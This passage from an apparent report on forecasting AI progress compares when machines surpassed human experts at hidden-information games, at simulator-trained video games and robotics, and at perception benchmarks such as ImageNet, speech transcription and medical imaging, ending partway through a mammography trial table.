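In 2007 researchers introduced a practical solution called *counterfactual regret minimisation*. The program plays against itself and, at each decision, calculates how much more each alternative would have earned. This difference is called regret, and the program then chooses alternatives with higher regret more often. Averaged over many rounds, its play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average if they play both seats equally often.

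*Poker AI* (Pinheiro, 2026) traces poker programs from Polaris through Cepheus, DeepStack and Libratus to Pluribus. Polaris narrowly beat a group of professionals in 2008 at two-player *limit* hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Cepheus essentially solved that game in 2015. In January 2017, Libratus beat four professionals at two-player *no-limit* hold'em, in which players may bet any amount they have. They played 120,000 hands, enough to rule out luck. Pluribus won the six-player version in 2019.

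Comparing games by size helps separate the effect of hidden cards from the effect of a big game. Two-player limit hold'em has about $10^{14}$ decision points, fewer than the number of positions in checkers, yet machines reached the top at least 14 years later than in checkers. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about $10^{160}$ decision points, close to Go's $10^{172}$ positions, and machines reached the top in these two games one year apart. The comparison is rough, because a decision point in poker covers every hand the opponent might hold. Even so, hidden information seems to have delayed machines by many years in the small game and hardly at all in the large one. That would make sense if the delay was mostly the wait for a suitable method, because the method for poker existed by the time computers were ready for a game as large as Go.

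### Bridge

Bridge is played by two pairs of partners, who first bid for the right to name the terms of play. Players also use their bids to tell their partners about their cards. Each player sees 13 cards during the bidding. The remaining 39 can be divided among the other three players in $39!/(13!)^3$ ways, or about $8 \times 10^{16}$, whereas a hold'em player can have only 1,326 hands.

Allis attributed the slow progress to bidding. Programmers had to specify by hand which cards each bid implied, and programs were bad at interpreting bids by opponents who used a different system. By 1994 he thought his own forecast of grand-master strength was somewhat optimistic.

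The best-known claim of a win came in March 2022. Brogan's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* reports that Nook, a program by the French start-up NukkAI, beat the records of eight world champions in Paris. According to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Beats Eight World Champions at Bridge*, the test was narrower than a full bridge match because it left out the bidding. The champions played 800 deals between them, in 80 sets of ten, and each played both their own cards and their partner's against robot opponents.

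Noam Brown, one of the two researchers behind Libratus, objected that Nook had skipped the hardest part of the game and had not played with people, who adapt in ways that a fixed robot does not. He wrote in a post that bridge "remains an unsolved challenge" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). On this evidence, Nook surpassed the champions at one part of bridge, so the match does not give a date for AI surpassing experts at the full game. Newer methods may have changed this since 2022.

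### Stratego and search with hidden pieces

In the board game Stratego, each side secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays secret until it fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an estimate of $10^{535}$ game states.

DeepMind's program DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 and placed third among the ranked human players on Gravon, an online Stratego site. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the program learned by self-play and chose its moves without search. Its developers judged that the search methods used in Go and poker would require too much computation for a game this complex.

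The poker methods relied on listing all 1,326 hands, with a probability and a value for each. No computer could store such a list for Stratego's $10^{33}$ arrangements. Gabriele Farina of MIT said that the poker techniques "definitely could not scale" to the game (quoted in Zewe 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*).

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) got round this in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* with a program called Ataraxos, which samples arrangements instead of listing them. They first trained one network to choose moves and predict results. They then trained a *belief network* on the finished program's games against itself, which recorded the true identity of every piece. Given what one player can see, the belief network generates plausible sets of identities for the hidden pieces, producing more likely sets more often.

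Before each move Ataraxos draws a collection of these possible boards. For each candidate move it plays the game forward from the sampled boards, with its move network making the choices for both sides. It stops at a fixed depth and averages the predicted results, which gives the candidate a value $Q(a)$. In chess the program would now simply pick the highest value. Doing that in Stratego would make it predictable, so Ataraxos adjusts its probabilities and then picks at random according to them:

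$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \left[\pi(a)\; u(a)^{\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta Q(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the move network's probability for move $a$, and $u(a)$ is the move's probability under a rule that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves. A larger $\eta$ gives more weight to the search, and a larger $\alpha$ keeps play more random. Training uses the same kind of update, so the search amounts to one more round of training on the current position. In matches, the program ran 1,000 playouts to a depth of 40 moves and took about 1.3 seconds per move.

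In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would have had about a 0.03% chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that could not adapt to him, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. This is a milder test than the adversaries trained against KataGo, but few of the other matches gave the human as much chance to find a flaw. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026.

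Versions of the program also won four 50-game series against top players of Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. The method produced the strongest programs to date in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese game with one player against two partners. Those programs were compared with other programs, so the results do not show that the method surpassed human experts.

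### Did hidden information delay success?

Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train. Its main training run used about one five-hundredth of the computing power and one thirtieth of the practice games that DeepNash's did. DeepNash fell short in 2022 because it needed a better method, both for learning stably against an opponent who is also changing and for searching without a list of every possibility. A lack of computing power doesn't explain the shortfall, since Ataraxos did better with far less.

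A forecaster who looked only at size would also have expected machines to master Stratego after 2016, because it is larger than Go on the available estimates. Stratego alone cannot show whether size or hidden information caused the delay, because it is both the largest game here and the one with the most hidden information. Limit hold'em is the better evidence that hidden information caused a separate delay, since it is small and machines still mastered it late. Scrabble shows that the delay can be short when bluffing matters little.

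Hidden information therefore delayed success, mainly by making the existing methods unusable until researchers found others. This matters for a forecast made now, because the replacements exist and now need little computing power. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play an online war game in which players cannot see most of the map. It learned by plain self-play from wins and losses alone, in seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A program only as good as its opponent would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

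All of these games have fixed rules, so they cannot test whether fixed rules are necessary. They can also all be simulated with little computation. Ataraxos learned from 163 million finished games, played on a simulator that its developers designed to make about 10 million board updates a second. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their claim about other uses to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators".

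## Testing simulators: video games and robots

Any program that applies the rules of a board game is a simulator of it. A video game is already a program, though a much more complicated one. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that Dota 2, a team battle game, runs on hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A robot has no simulator until someone models enough of the physics. Comparing these domains helps show whether having a simulator predicted when machines surpassed human experts, and whether its accuracy or its speed mattered more.

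### What a simulator supplies

A program can lose millions of games in a simulator without breaking equipment or tiring out an opponent. It gets an exact score at the end of each game, and it can practise faster than real time or in many copies of the simulator at once.

A simulator can also start from any position its developers choose. Straka and colleagues used this to train their program for Generals.io, the online war game in which it beat the two strongest human players. A player wins by capturing the enemy's base, but a program that moves at random on a full-size board almost never does so, which leaves it too few wins to learn from. The researchers therefore began with the two bases two to six steps apart. When the program won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random opponent, they moved the bases further apart. The last of the five stages used the distances of the real game.

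### Temporal-difference learning in TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, which narrowly lost to the backgammon world champion in 1998, learned from about 1.5 million games against itself. A person playing 20 games a day would need about 200 years to play that many.

The program's neural network estimated each side's chances from a position $s$, and these chances can be written as a single value $V(s)$. After each roll, the program listed its legal plays, scored the resulting positions with the network, and chose the play that led to the best position. The simulator only had to roll the dice and apply the rules.

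The program learned by *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects each estimate using the one that follows it. Straka (2026), in *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, gives the general form of the error at step $t$:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. In backgammon the reward is zero until the game ends and no discount is needed, so the error is the change in the estimate from one position to the next. Suppose the network estimates a 60% chance of winning, and 45% a turn later. The error is −0.15, so the first estimate was probably too high, and training lowers it. At the end of the game the real result replaces the next estimate. Estimates for the last few positions therefore become accurate first, and the improvement spreads back towards the opening.

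TD-Gammon also passed part of each correction to earlier positions in the game:

$$\Delta w = \alpha\, \delta_t \sum_{k=1}^{t} \lambda^{t-k}\, \nabla_w V(s_k)$$

The step size $\alpha$ affects how much the weights $w$ change, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the correction fades for older positions. The dice probably helped too, because they forced the program into a wide variety of positions.

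### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero used its simulator much more heavily, because it needed one to choose each move as well as to play whole games. Its training repeated a loop of search, self-play and network updates, and search accounted for most of the simulator use. From the current position, the program followed a line of play, preferring moves that looked good or that it had rarely tried. When it reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the program used that value to update its estimates of the moves that led there. It did this hundreds of times before each move, then favoured the moves it had tried most often.

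The loop works because the network plays better with search than without it, so each round of search gives it stronger play to imitate. TD-Gammon could learn only from its own next estimate until the game ended.

This kind of search needs a simulator that can return to an earlier position and try a different move. That takes almost no computation in chess, but a lot in a video game with hundreds of moving units and a hidden map. The programs for Dota 2 and StarCraft II therefore learned without search.

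### Dota 2 and StarCraft II in 2019

A Dota 2 match is played between two teams of five and lasts about 45 minutes. Each player controls one character, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, played about 45,000 years of the game against itself over ten months, according to OpenAI (2019).

Berner and colleagues ran each game at about half of real speed because this let them fit more than twice as many games on the same machines. OpenAI reports an average of 250 years of play per day, which at that speed implies about 180,000 games running at once.

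On 13 April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. A team exactly as strong as OG would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. OpenAI then let the public play the program for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games against it.

The match used a reduced version of Dota 2. Players could choose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and OpenAI removed the items that let one player control several units. Hand-written rules made some of the program's choices, such as the order in which to buy items. The program also received all the visible information at once, while a human has to click around the map to find it. OpenAI tried training with 25 heroes, but with the added heroes the program reached only about the 95th percentile of players before the match. OpenAI retired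 the program from competition after the match. The earliest date claimed for AI surpassing human experts at Dota 2, 2019, therefore applies only to the reduced game, and no date is defensible for the full game.

Dota 2 is also a test of whether AI needs fixed rules to succeed, because its publisher, Valve, changes the game regularly. OpenAI kept updating the version it used, and moved to version 7.21d eight days before the match with OG. After such changes, the team built a new network that behaved as much like the old one as possible and continued training from there. It did this more than 20 times in ten months. This approach had a drawback, since a program trained from scratch for two months on the final version alone won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. But the changing rules did not prevent success, because each update to the game also updated the simulator.

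In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each at StarCraft II, a two-player war game. According to Synced (2019), the matches used an old version of the game (4.6.2), a single map, and only one of the three factions, or races. AlphaStar could also see the whole map at once. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* adds that TLO was not playing his usual race.

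*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a later version that played all three races under stricter conditions. It saw the map through a movable camera and could make at most 22 distinct actions in five seconds. Twelve programs trained together for 44 days, each running 16,000 matches at a time. DeepMind tested the trained system on version 4.9.3 of the game. The publisher had changed the available maps a few weeks earlier, so DeepMind used the four that remained instead of retraining.

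AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players but could not beat the world's best, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so it did not surpass the experts.

Even huge amounts of simulated play were not enough for StarCraft II without human data. AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded human games, and later training penalised it for straying far from human play. In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues rated a program trained without human data at 149, while the game's built-in "very easy" opponent rated 418. A version trained with all the human data reached 1540. They think a program exploring on its own is very unlikely to find strategies that succeed only after thousands of correct steps.

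### Generals.io with a faster simulator

Straka built two programs for Generals.io, one with a slow simulator and one with a fast one, which allows an unusually direct test of the effect of simulator speed.

A strategy-game program reported in 2025 trained on a simulator that ran about 3,500 steps per second, too slow for it to learn from wins and losses alone. It therefore began by imitating 16,320 games by strong humans. It then practised against a small pool of its own earlier versions, with extra rewards for gaining land, armies and castles. After about 143 million practice steps, it reached the top 25 on the game's public ladder, but it won only about 10% of its games against the very best humans.

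Straka then rewrote the simulator to run entirely on a graphics processor, which raised its speed to about 50 million steps per second, by his account a 10,000-fold increase. A later benchmark by Straka and colleagues found a smaller gain, partly because the old simulator ran faster on their test machine. The new simulator was 78 times faster on identical hardware and about 4,900 times faster when it ran on a graphics processor. When the team replayed 10,000 ranked games in it, every cell matched the real game on every turn.

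The new program trained for 260 billion steps, which would have taken more than a year at the old speed. It needed none of the three workarounds. It came first in all ten weekly standings over two months in 2026 and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Others have since built on the published simulator, and Straka reported that his program had fallen to second place.

Besides the change in speed, the second program had a different type of network and more computing power. But a controlled experiment supports Straka's explanation. Extra rewards put a program 150 Elo points ahead after one day of training but only 90 points ahead after two, so workarounds of this kind seem to lose value with more practice.

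### From simulation to physical skill

OpenAI warned in 2019 that the amount of experience its method needed "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". It had got round this for one task by training a program in simulation to turn a block with a robotic hand, then running the same program on a real hand. But a program trained this way may learn behaviour that works only because of small errors in the simulator, a problem called the *gap between simulation and reality*.

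The racing game Gran Turismo has no such gap, because programs practise and compete inside the same software. In July 2021 Sony AI's program GT Sophy lost a team event to some of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. After more training it won the rematch in October by 104 to 52, and *Nature* published the work in 2022. The game ran on PlayStation consoles at normal speed, so Sony AI needed many consoles to give the program enough practice.

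Drone racing does have a gap between simulator and reality. In June 2022 Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, raced three human champions, winning 15 of 25 races and recording the fastest time, according to results published in *Nature* in 2023. But an evenly matched drone would win at least 15 of 25 races 21% of the time. The researchers trained Swift in a simulator that used standard flight physics. They then flew the real drone, measured how its motion and its estimates of its own position differed from the simulator's, added those errors to the simulator, and trained the drone further. The whole process took about an hour of computing. In 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout event in Abu Dhabi, which strengthened the case that machines were ahead.

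Table tennis is harder because the ball spins, bounces off two surfaces, and comes from an opponent who is trying to mislead. Sony AI's robot Ace is an arm with eight joints and a racket. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot*, by Peter Dürr and colleagues (*Nature*, April 2026), reported its first results. Ace won three of five matches against elite players but lost both against professionals (Nature Asia, *Robotics*, 2026). Those matches took place in April 2025. In December it won one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

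Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores of 24 more matches that Ace played against professionals between February and April 2026. Ace won 17.

| Opponent | Event | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | Women's | 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Miyuu Kihara | Women's | 13 | 3 of 3 |
| Maki Shiomi | Women's | 32 | 5 of 6 |
| Takako Nagao | Women's | 195 | 3 of 3 |
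| Tonin Ryuzaki | Men's | 99 | 1 of 3 |
| Shunsuke Okano | Men's | 179 | 2 of 2 |
| Fumiya Igarashi | Men's | 211 | 1 of 2 |
| Daito Ono | Men's | 296 | 0 of 3 |

Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women and 4 of 10 against men, none of whom had ever ranked above 99th. Hirano thought it could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, which fits the scores. On this evidence, Ace has not surpassed the best specialists. The record may also overstate Ace's ability, because all the opponents were unfamiliar with the robot and 14 of the 24 matches had no outside umpires.

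### How Ace's developers closed the gap

Ace learned its rallies in simulation, so the simulator had to reproduce both the robot and the ball. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) explain how they modelled the arm. At its top speed of 22 metres per second, the racket trails its commanded position by up to 12.8 centimetres, about three times the width of the ball, mostly because of a delay of a few thousandths of a second. The researchers measured how each joint responded to commands and built the delay into the simulator. They estimated that the remaining error in the racket's position averaged 0.056 centimetres, well within their target of 0.4.

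Sony AI used separate models for the ball's flight, its bounce off the table and its contact with the racket. Each combined physics equations with a machine-learning model that predicted the equations' errors. The company refined all three with data from matches. It also practised each serve in simulation with many slightly different ball tosses, so that the serve would still work when the real toss varied.

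The simulator could not reproduce human opponents, so Sony AI started Ace's simulated practice from shots recorded in real play, and had to find stronger players to learn what stronger shots looked like. Some skills still carried over to situations that the developers had not modelled well. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) gives the example of balls that clip the net, which Ace could return even though they are rare and hard to simulate.

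Some of Ace's improvement came from better hardware rather than the simulator. Mukai and colleagues say no commercial industrial robot was fast enough to compete with professionals, so they designed their own. Before the 2026 matches, the team fitted stronger motors in two joints and cut more than four kilograms from the base.

A tennis match in Beijing in August 2026 is much weaker evidence. A humanoid robot from the company Galbot traded shots with the former champion Zheng Jie, but Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) gives no score.

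### Cloth and traffic

Cloth is harder to simulate than a table tennis ball, whose position, velocity and spin can be described with nine numbers. A shirt can bend at every point, and its layers slide and catch on one another, so a small error in modeling friction can produce a completely different fold. Developers have often skipped simulation and trained robots on recordings of people steering robot arms. Physical Intelligence, an American company, used this approach for a robot that could fold laundry in 2024. No folding robot is known to have a record against skilled workers comparable to Ace's match results.

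The physics of a car is well understood, but a driving simulator also has to predict how pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers will react to the car. Developers can build such simulators from recorded traffic, but a recording cannot show how people would have reacted if the car had done something else.

Driverless taxis are nevertheless in commercial use. By late 2025, Waymo, the largest American operator, had logged more than 100 million miles without a driver in the car. The company reports that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the same cities. This comparison is with ordinary drivers, so it does not show whether the cars have surpassed the best drivers.

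### Existence, accuracy or speed

The existence of a simulator poorly predicts when AI will surpass human experts. StarCraft II came out in 2010 and Dota 2 in 2013, so both had complete simulators for years before the AI results of 2019. Computers could apply the rules of Go decades before AlphaGo.

The order in which machines surpassed people at physical tasks fits the accuracy of the simulators. Machines first beat the best players in a racing game, where the simulator is exact, and then, probably, in drone racing, where a few real flights were enough to correct the simulator. In table tennis, which needed detailed models of spin and contact, Ace is still behind the best men. No date can be given for handling cloth or driving in traffic, where simulators are weakest. But this is a short list, and hardware could explain part of the order, since racing drones were easy to obtain and a fast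 enough table tennis robot was not. Accuracy also cannot explain the order in which machines surpassed people at the games, because their simulators were all exact.

Speed matters because it determines how much practice developers can give a program. They can run many slow copies of a simulator instead of one fast one, as the half-speed Dota games and the real-time PlayStations show. The Generals.io programs are the best evidence that faster practice can bring forward the date when AI surpasses human experts. But the amount of practice needed varies widely, from an hour of computing for a racing drone to 45,000 years of play for a reduced version of Dota 2. Forecasters therefore can't infer much from simulator speed about which of two domains will come first unless they also know how much practice each one needs. That amount can also change, as it did in Stratego, where DeepNash lost ground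 to Ataraxos after a better method cut the practice needed thirtyfold.

The most useful measurements for forecasting progress on a physical task are how often behaviour learned in simulation fails in the real world and how much real data it takes to correct the failures. Developers can measure both years before a machine is ready to compete with an expert. Both are harder to measure when the simulator leaves out other people, because people may change their behaviour in response to the machine.

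## Testing stationarity and labelled archives: perception

Programs matched people on well-known tests of seeing and hearing between 2015 and 2017, even though perception has no written rules for them to apply and no simulator for them to practise in. They learned from large labelled archives instead, which were useful because the patterns in them hardly changed.

### What the archives supplied

Researchers released ImageNet, the best-known of these archives, in 2009. They took photographs from Flickr and paid online workers to check what each one showed. An annual contest gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per test image, and its *top-5 error* was the share of images for which all five were wrong. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in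 2014. The biggest drop came in 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto cut the winning error from 25.8% to 16.4%.

Because the archives were open, many groups could work on the same problem and compare scores. *How Small is Big Enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2024) studied the influence of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, labelled mostly by graduate students. It was small enough to use on a personal computer, so researchers tried out network designs on it before training them on ImageNet. Among 28,393 machine-learning publications from 2010 to 2022, those that used CIFAR-10 drew more academic citations early on and still draw more citations from patents. These citations show that researchers built on the archive, but not that neural networks would have failed without it. A lack of computing power had also held the field back until shortly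 before, since the basic methods dated from the 1980s.

### Where the 5.1% human error came from

The contest's organisers also tested people. Their web page showed an image beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. A second annotator practised on only 100 images and had an error of 12.0% on 258 test images. Nearly half of that annotator's mistakes came from overlooking the right category.

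One practised person's score thus became "human-level performance". In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the first error rate below it, 4.94%. The human score was based on 1,500 images, which gives it a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, so the gap of 0.16 points is too small to show that the model did better. He and colleagues also cautioned that their result did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Later that year the same group won the contest with an error rate of 3.57%, which is outside the margin.

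A more careful measurement put the human level higher. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) describe a year-long experiment in which five of the researchers learned the categories. They wrote a 400-page labelling guide and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience about the hardest of the 118 breeds.

They also replaced the scoring with *multi-label accuracy*, which allows one guess and accepts any answer that the reviewers judged correct. Allowing five guesses can make a hard distinction trivial, since a program that recognizes a turtle can name all five turtle categories. Scoring one guess against a single label is too strict, because about a fifth of the images have more than one correct answer.

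On this measure the best labeller scored 97.3% and the best model of 2020 scored 95.5%, which Shankar and colleagues call comparable. The five labellers scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015. Three of the labellers had reviewed the test images before and avoided them for six months to forget them, but the best scorer had never seen the images. If machines reached the top of the human range only in 2020, they took eight years to cross it, not the three given earlier.

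It is unclear when networks surpassed the best human labeller on ImageNet. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large Google network had made on the benchmark's multi-label test images. The reviewers decided that 298 were correct, unclear or the fault of a bad label, which raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 40% of the remaining mistakes were obvious, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle. The reviewers rechecked only answers that had been marked wrong, so the review could hardly have lowered the score. The 97.9% is therefore a poor comparison with the best labeller's 97.3%.

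### Switchboard and the disputed human figure

Switchboard is a collection of telephone conversations in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. CallHome, a companion test, has calls between friends and relatives. Researchers score both by *word error rate*:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number of missing words, $I$ the number of extra words, and $N$ the number of words spoken.

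For years people cited 4% as the human error rate for transcribing conversational speech. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) could trace the figure only to a "personal communication". The Microsoft team measured the human rate by adding the test recordings to a weekly batch already going to a commercial transcription company, without telling the transcribers that these recordings were special. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it.

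*English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes IBM's own commissioned measurement. Three transcribers chosen for the quality of their past work each transcribed the whole test, and a fourth checked the results. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 hours per hour of speech.

| | Switchboard error | CallHome error |
|---|---|---|
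| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The Switchboard test has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's claim of parity rested on a difference of roughly 21 words. All three of IBM's transcribers beat Microsoft's human figure on both tests once the fourth had checked their work. Which figure is right depends on what "expert" means. Microsoft measured professionals under ordinary working conditions. IBM's figure is closer to the best that specialists can do with time and checking, but few clients pay for 14 hours of work on an hour of audio. Microsoft's system reached 5.1% on Switchboard in August 2017, which at least equalled IBM's stricter human figure on that test.

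No system had done so on CallHome, because the test did not resemble the training archive as stationarity requires. IBM trained on nearly 2,000 hours of speech, only 15 of them from CallHome. Saon and colleagues point out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training recordings. IBM's system was 0.4 points behind the best transcriber on Switchboard and 3.5 points behind on CallHome, though the team, method and year were the same. CallHome was harder for people too, but by much less.

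### Fresh images from the same source

ImageNet's test images come from the same collection as its training images, so a high score is weak evidence that the learned patterns hold for new images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues gathered 10,000 new photographs, repeating the original collection process as closely as they could, with the same website and images from a similar period. With one guess per image, models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new photographs, and the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

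They split the change in error into parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_S$ is the error on the old test images and $L_{S'}$ the error on the new ones. $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors on the unlimited supplies of images from which the old and new sets were drawn. The first bracket measures how much developers had tuned their models to the old test, the second measures how much the supply had changed, and the third measures the effect of chance in sampling.

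With 10,000 images, luck accounts for only about one point of the lost accuracy. Tuning to the old test should have hurt the newest models most, because they had the most chances to adapt, yet each point gained on the old test brought about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation is a difference in the images. The new ones seemed slightly harder, and the loss almost vanished when Recht and colleagues used only the easiest candidate images.

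Engstrom, Ilyas et al. (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the extra difficulty to how the replication chose its images. The replication selected them by the share of online workers who agreed that a picture showed a given object. These shares are noisy, so some new images scored high by luck and were harder than old images with the same score. After correction for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

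So most of the drop came from harder pictures. But practised people did not find them harder, as these multi-label accuracies from Shankar and colleagues show:

| Labeller or model | Original images | Fresh images |
|---|---|---|
| Best human labeller | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| Weakest human labeller | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| FixRes, trained on a billion extra images | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% |

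FixRes beat two of the five people on the original images but none of them on the new ones, because of a change too small for people to notice.

Vision models have since become better at handling distorted images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tested 58 models and 19 students on pictures with artificial distortions, such as a mosaic of unrelated photographs. The best models matched or beat the best students. The students had only 2.5 seconds per picture and no long training, so they were easier to beat than the five labellers. The researchers had to invent new distortions because older tests relied on blur and noise, which are already common in the huge collections of web images that modern models learn from. Part of the improvement since 2020 therefore comes from training archives so broad that few conditions are new to the models.

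### Accents, children, noise and whispering

The history of speech recognition is similar. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, over 300 times as much as IBM's system. Whisper handles accents well, but its accuracy still depends on the speaker's first language, according to research cited in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025).

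Children's speech is harder to recognise than adults'. *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports word error rates of 21.3% for Whisper, 30.3% for Microsoft's Azure service and 49.0% for Google's. Google's service had not improved on the same kind of speech since 2017, although speech recognition as a whole had improved greatly.

*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports machine error rates above 80% in heavy noise, while people still caught 80% of the key words when the noise was as loud as the speech. This evidence is weak because there were only nine listeners, some of the human figures came from earlier studies, and the designers chose tasks likely to favour people. The paper also doesn't cover systems released since.

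*Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested dictation systems in November 2026. On normal speech, every system got between 0.8% and 2.5% of words wrong. On whispered speech, four systems left out 26–32% of the words, while the others left out at most 3%. One of the four, Alibaba's Qwen, failed mainly because of a separate program that decides whether anybody is speaking before the recogniser gets the audio. Relaxing that program's settings cut Qwen's missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%, which shows that a system can fail in new conditions even when its central model would work.

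### Medical images in new hospitals and on new scanners

Medicine's first widely accepted success came in 2016, when a Google team reported in *JAMA* that a network could detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina about as well as ophthalmologists. The network learned from an archive of 128,175 photographs, each graded by three to seven specialists to even out individual mistakes. At one setting it caught 90.3% of the cases that needed referral and correctly cleared 98.1% of the others. In 2018 American regulators authorised IDx-DR, a similar system that decides without a doctor, after a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. IDx-DR caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The trial judged these results against a specialist reading centre's grades and did not compare the system with doctors doing the same job.

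Photographs of retinas differ between clinics even when the retinas do not. When Google tried its grading system in Thai clinics, the system rejected 21% of the images from the first six months as too poor to grade, partly because nurses had taken them in badly lit rooms.

A change of scanner can reduce accuracy more. In 2018 DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London described a system in *Nature Medicine* that read three-dimensional eye scans and recommended how urgently to refer the patient. Its error rate was 5.5% on the type of scanner that had produced its training data and 46.6% on another manufacturer's. One network mapped the tissues in the scan, and another made the diagnosis from the map. The team retrained only the mapping network, on a small set of scans from the new machine, and the error rate on that machine fell to 3.4%.

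A neural network can learn the wrong pattern from chest X-rays. John Zech and colleagues, writing in *PLOS Medicine* in 2018, trained a network to detect pneumonia using images from two American institutions. Its chance of ranking a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it was 93% at those two and 82% at a third. The network could also identify an image's institution almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common at one of the training institutions, so recognising where an image came from helped predict pneumonia at those institutions but not elsewhere.

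### Mammography trials and the radiologist's job

Breast screening has the best evidence on how AI performs in daily use. In 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system outperformed six radiologists on 500 stored mammograms. ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study published in 2023, compared several ways of reading mammograms from the same 55,581 women. AI alone found 246 cancers, about as many as the 250 found by two radiologists, and one radiologist with AI found 261.

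MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard mammogram reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
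|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
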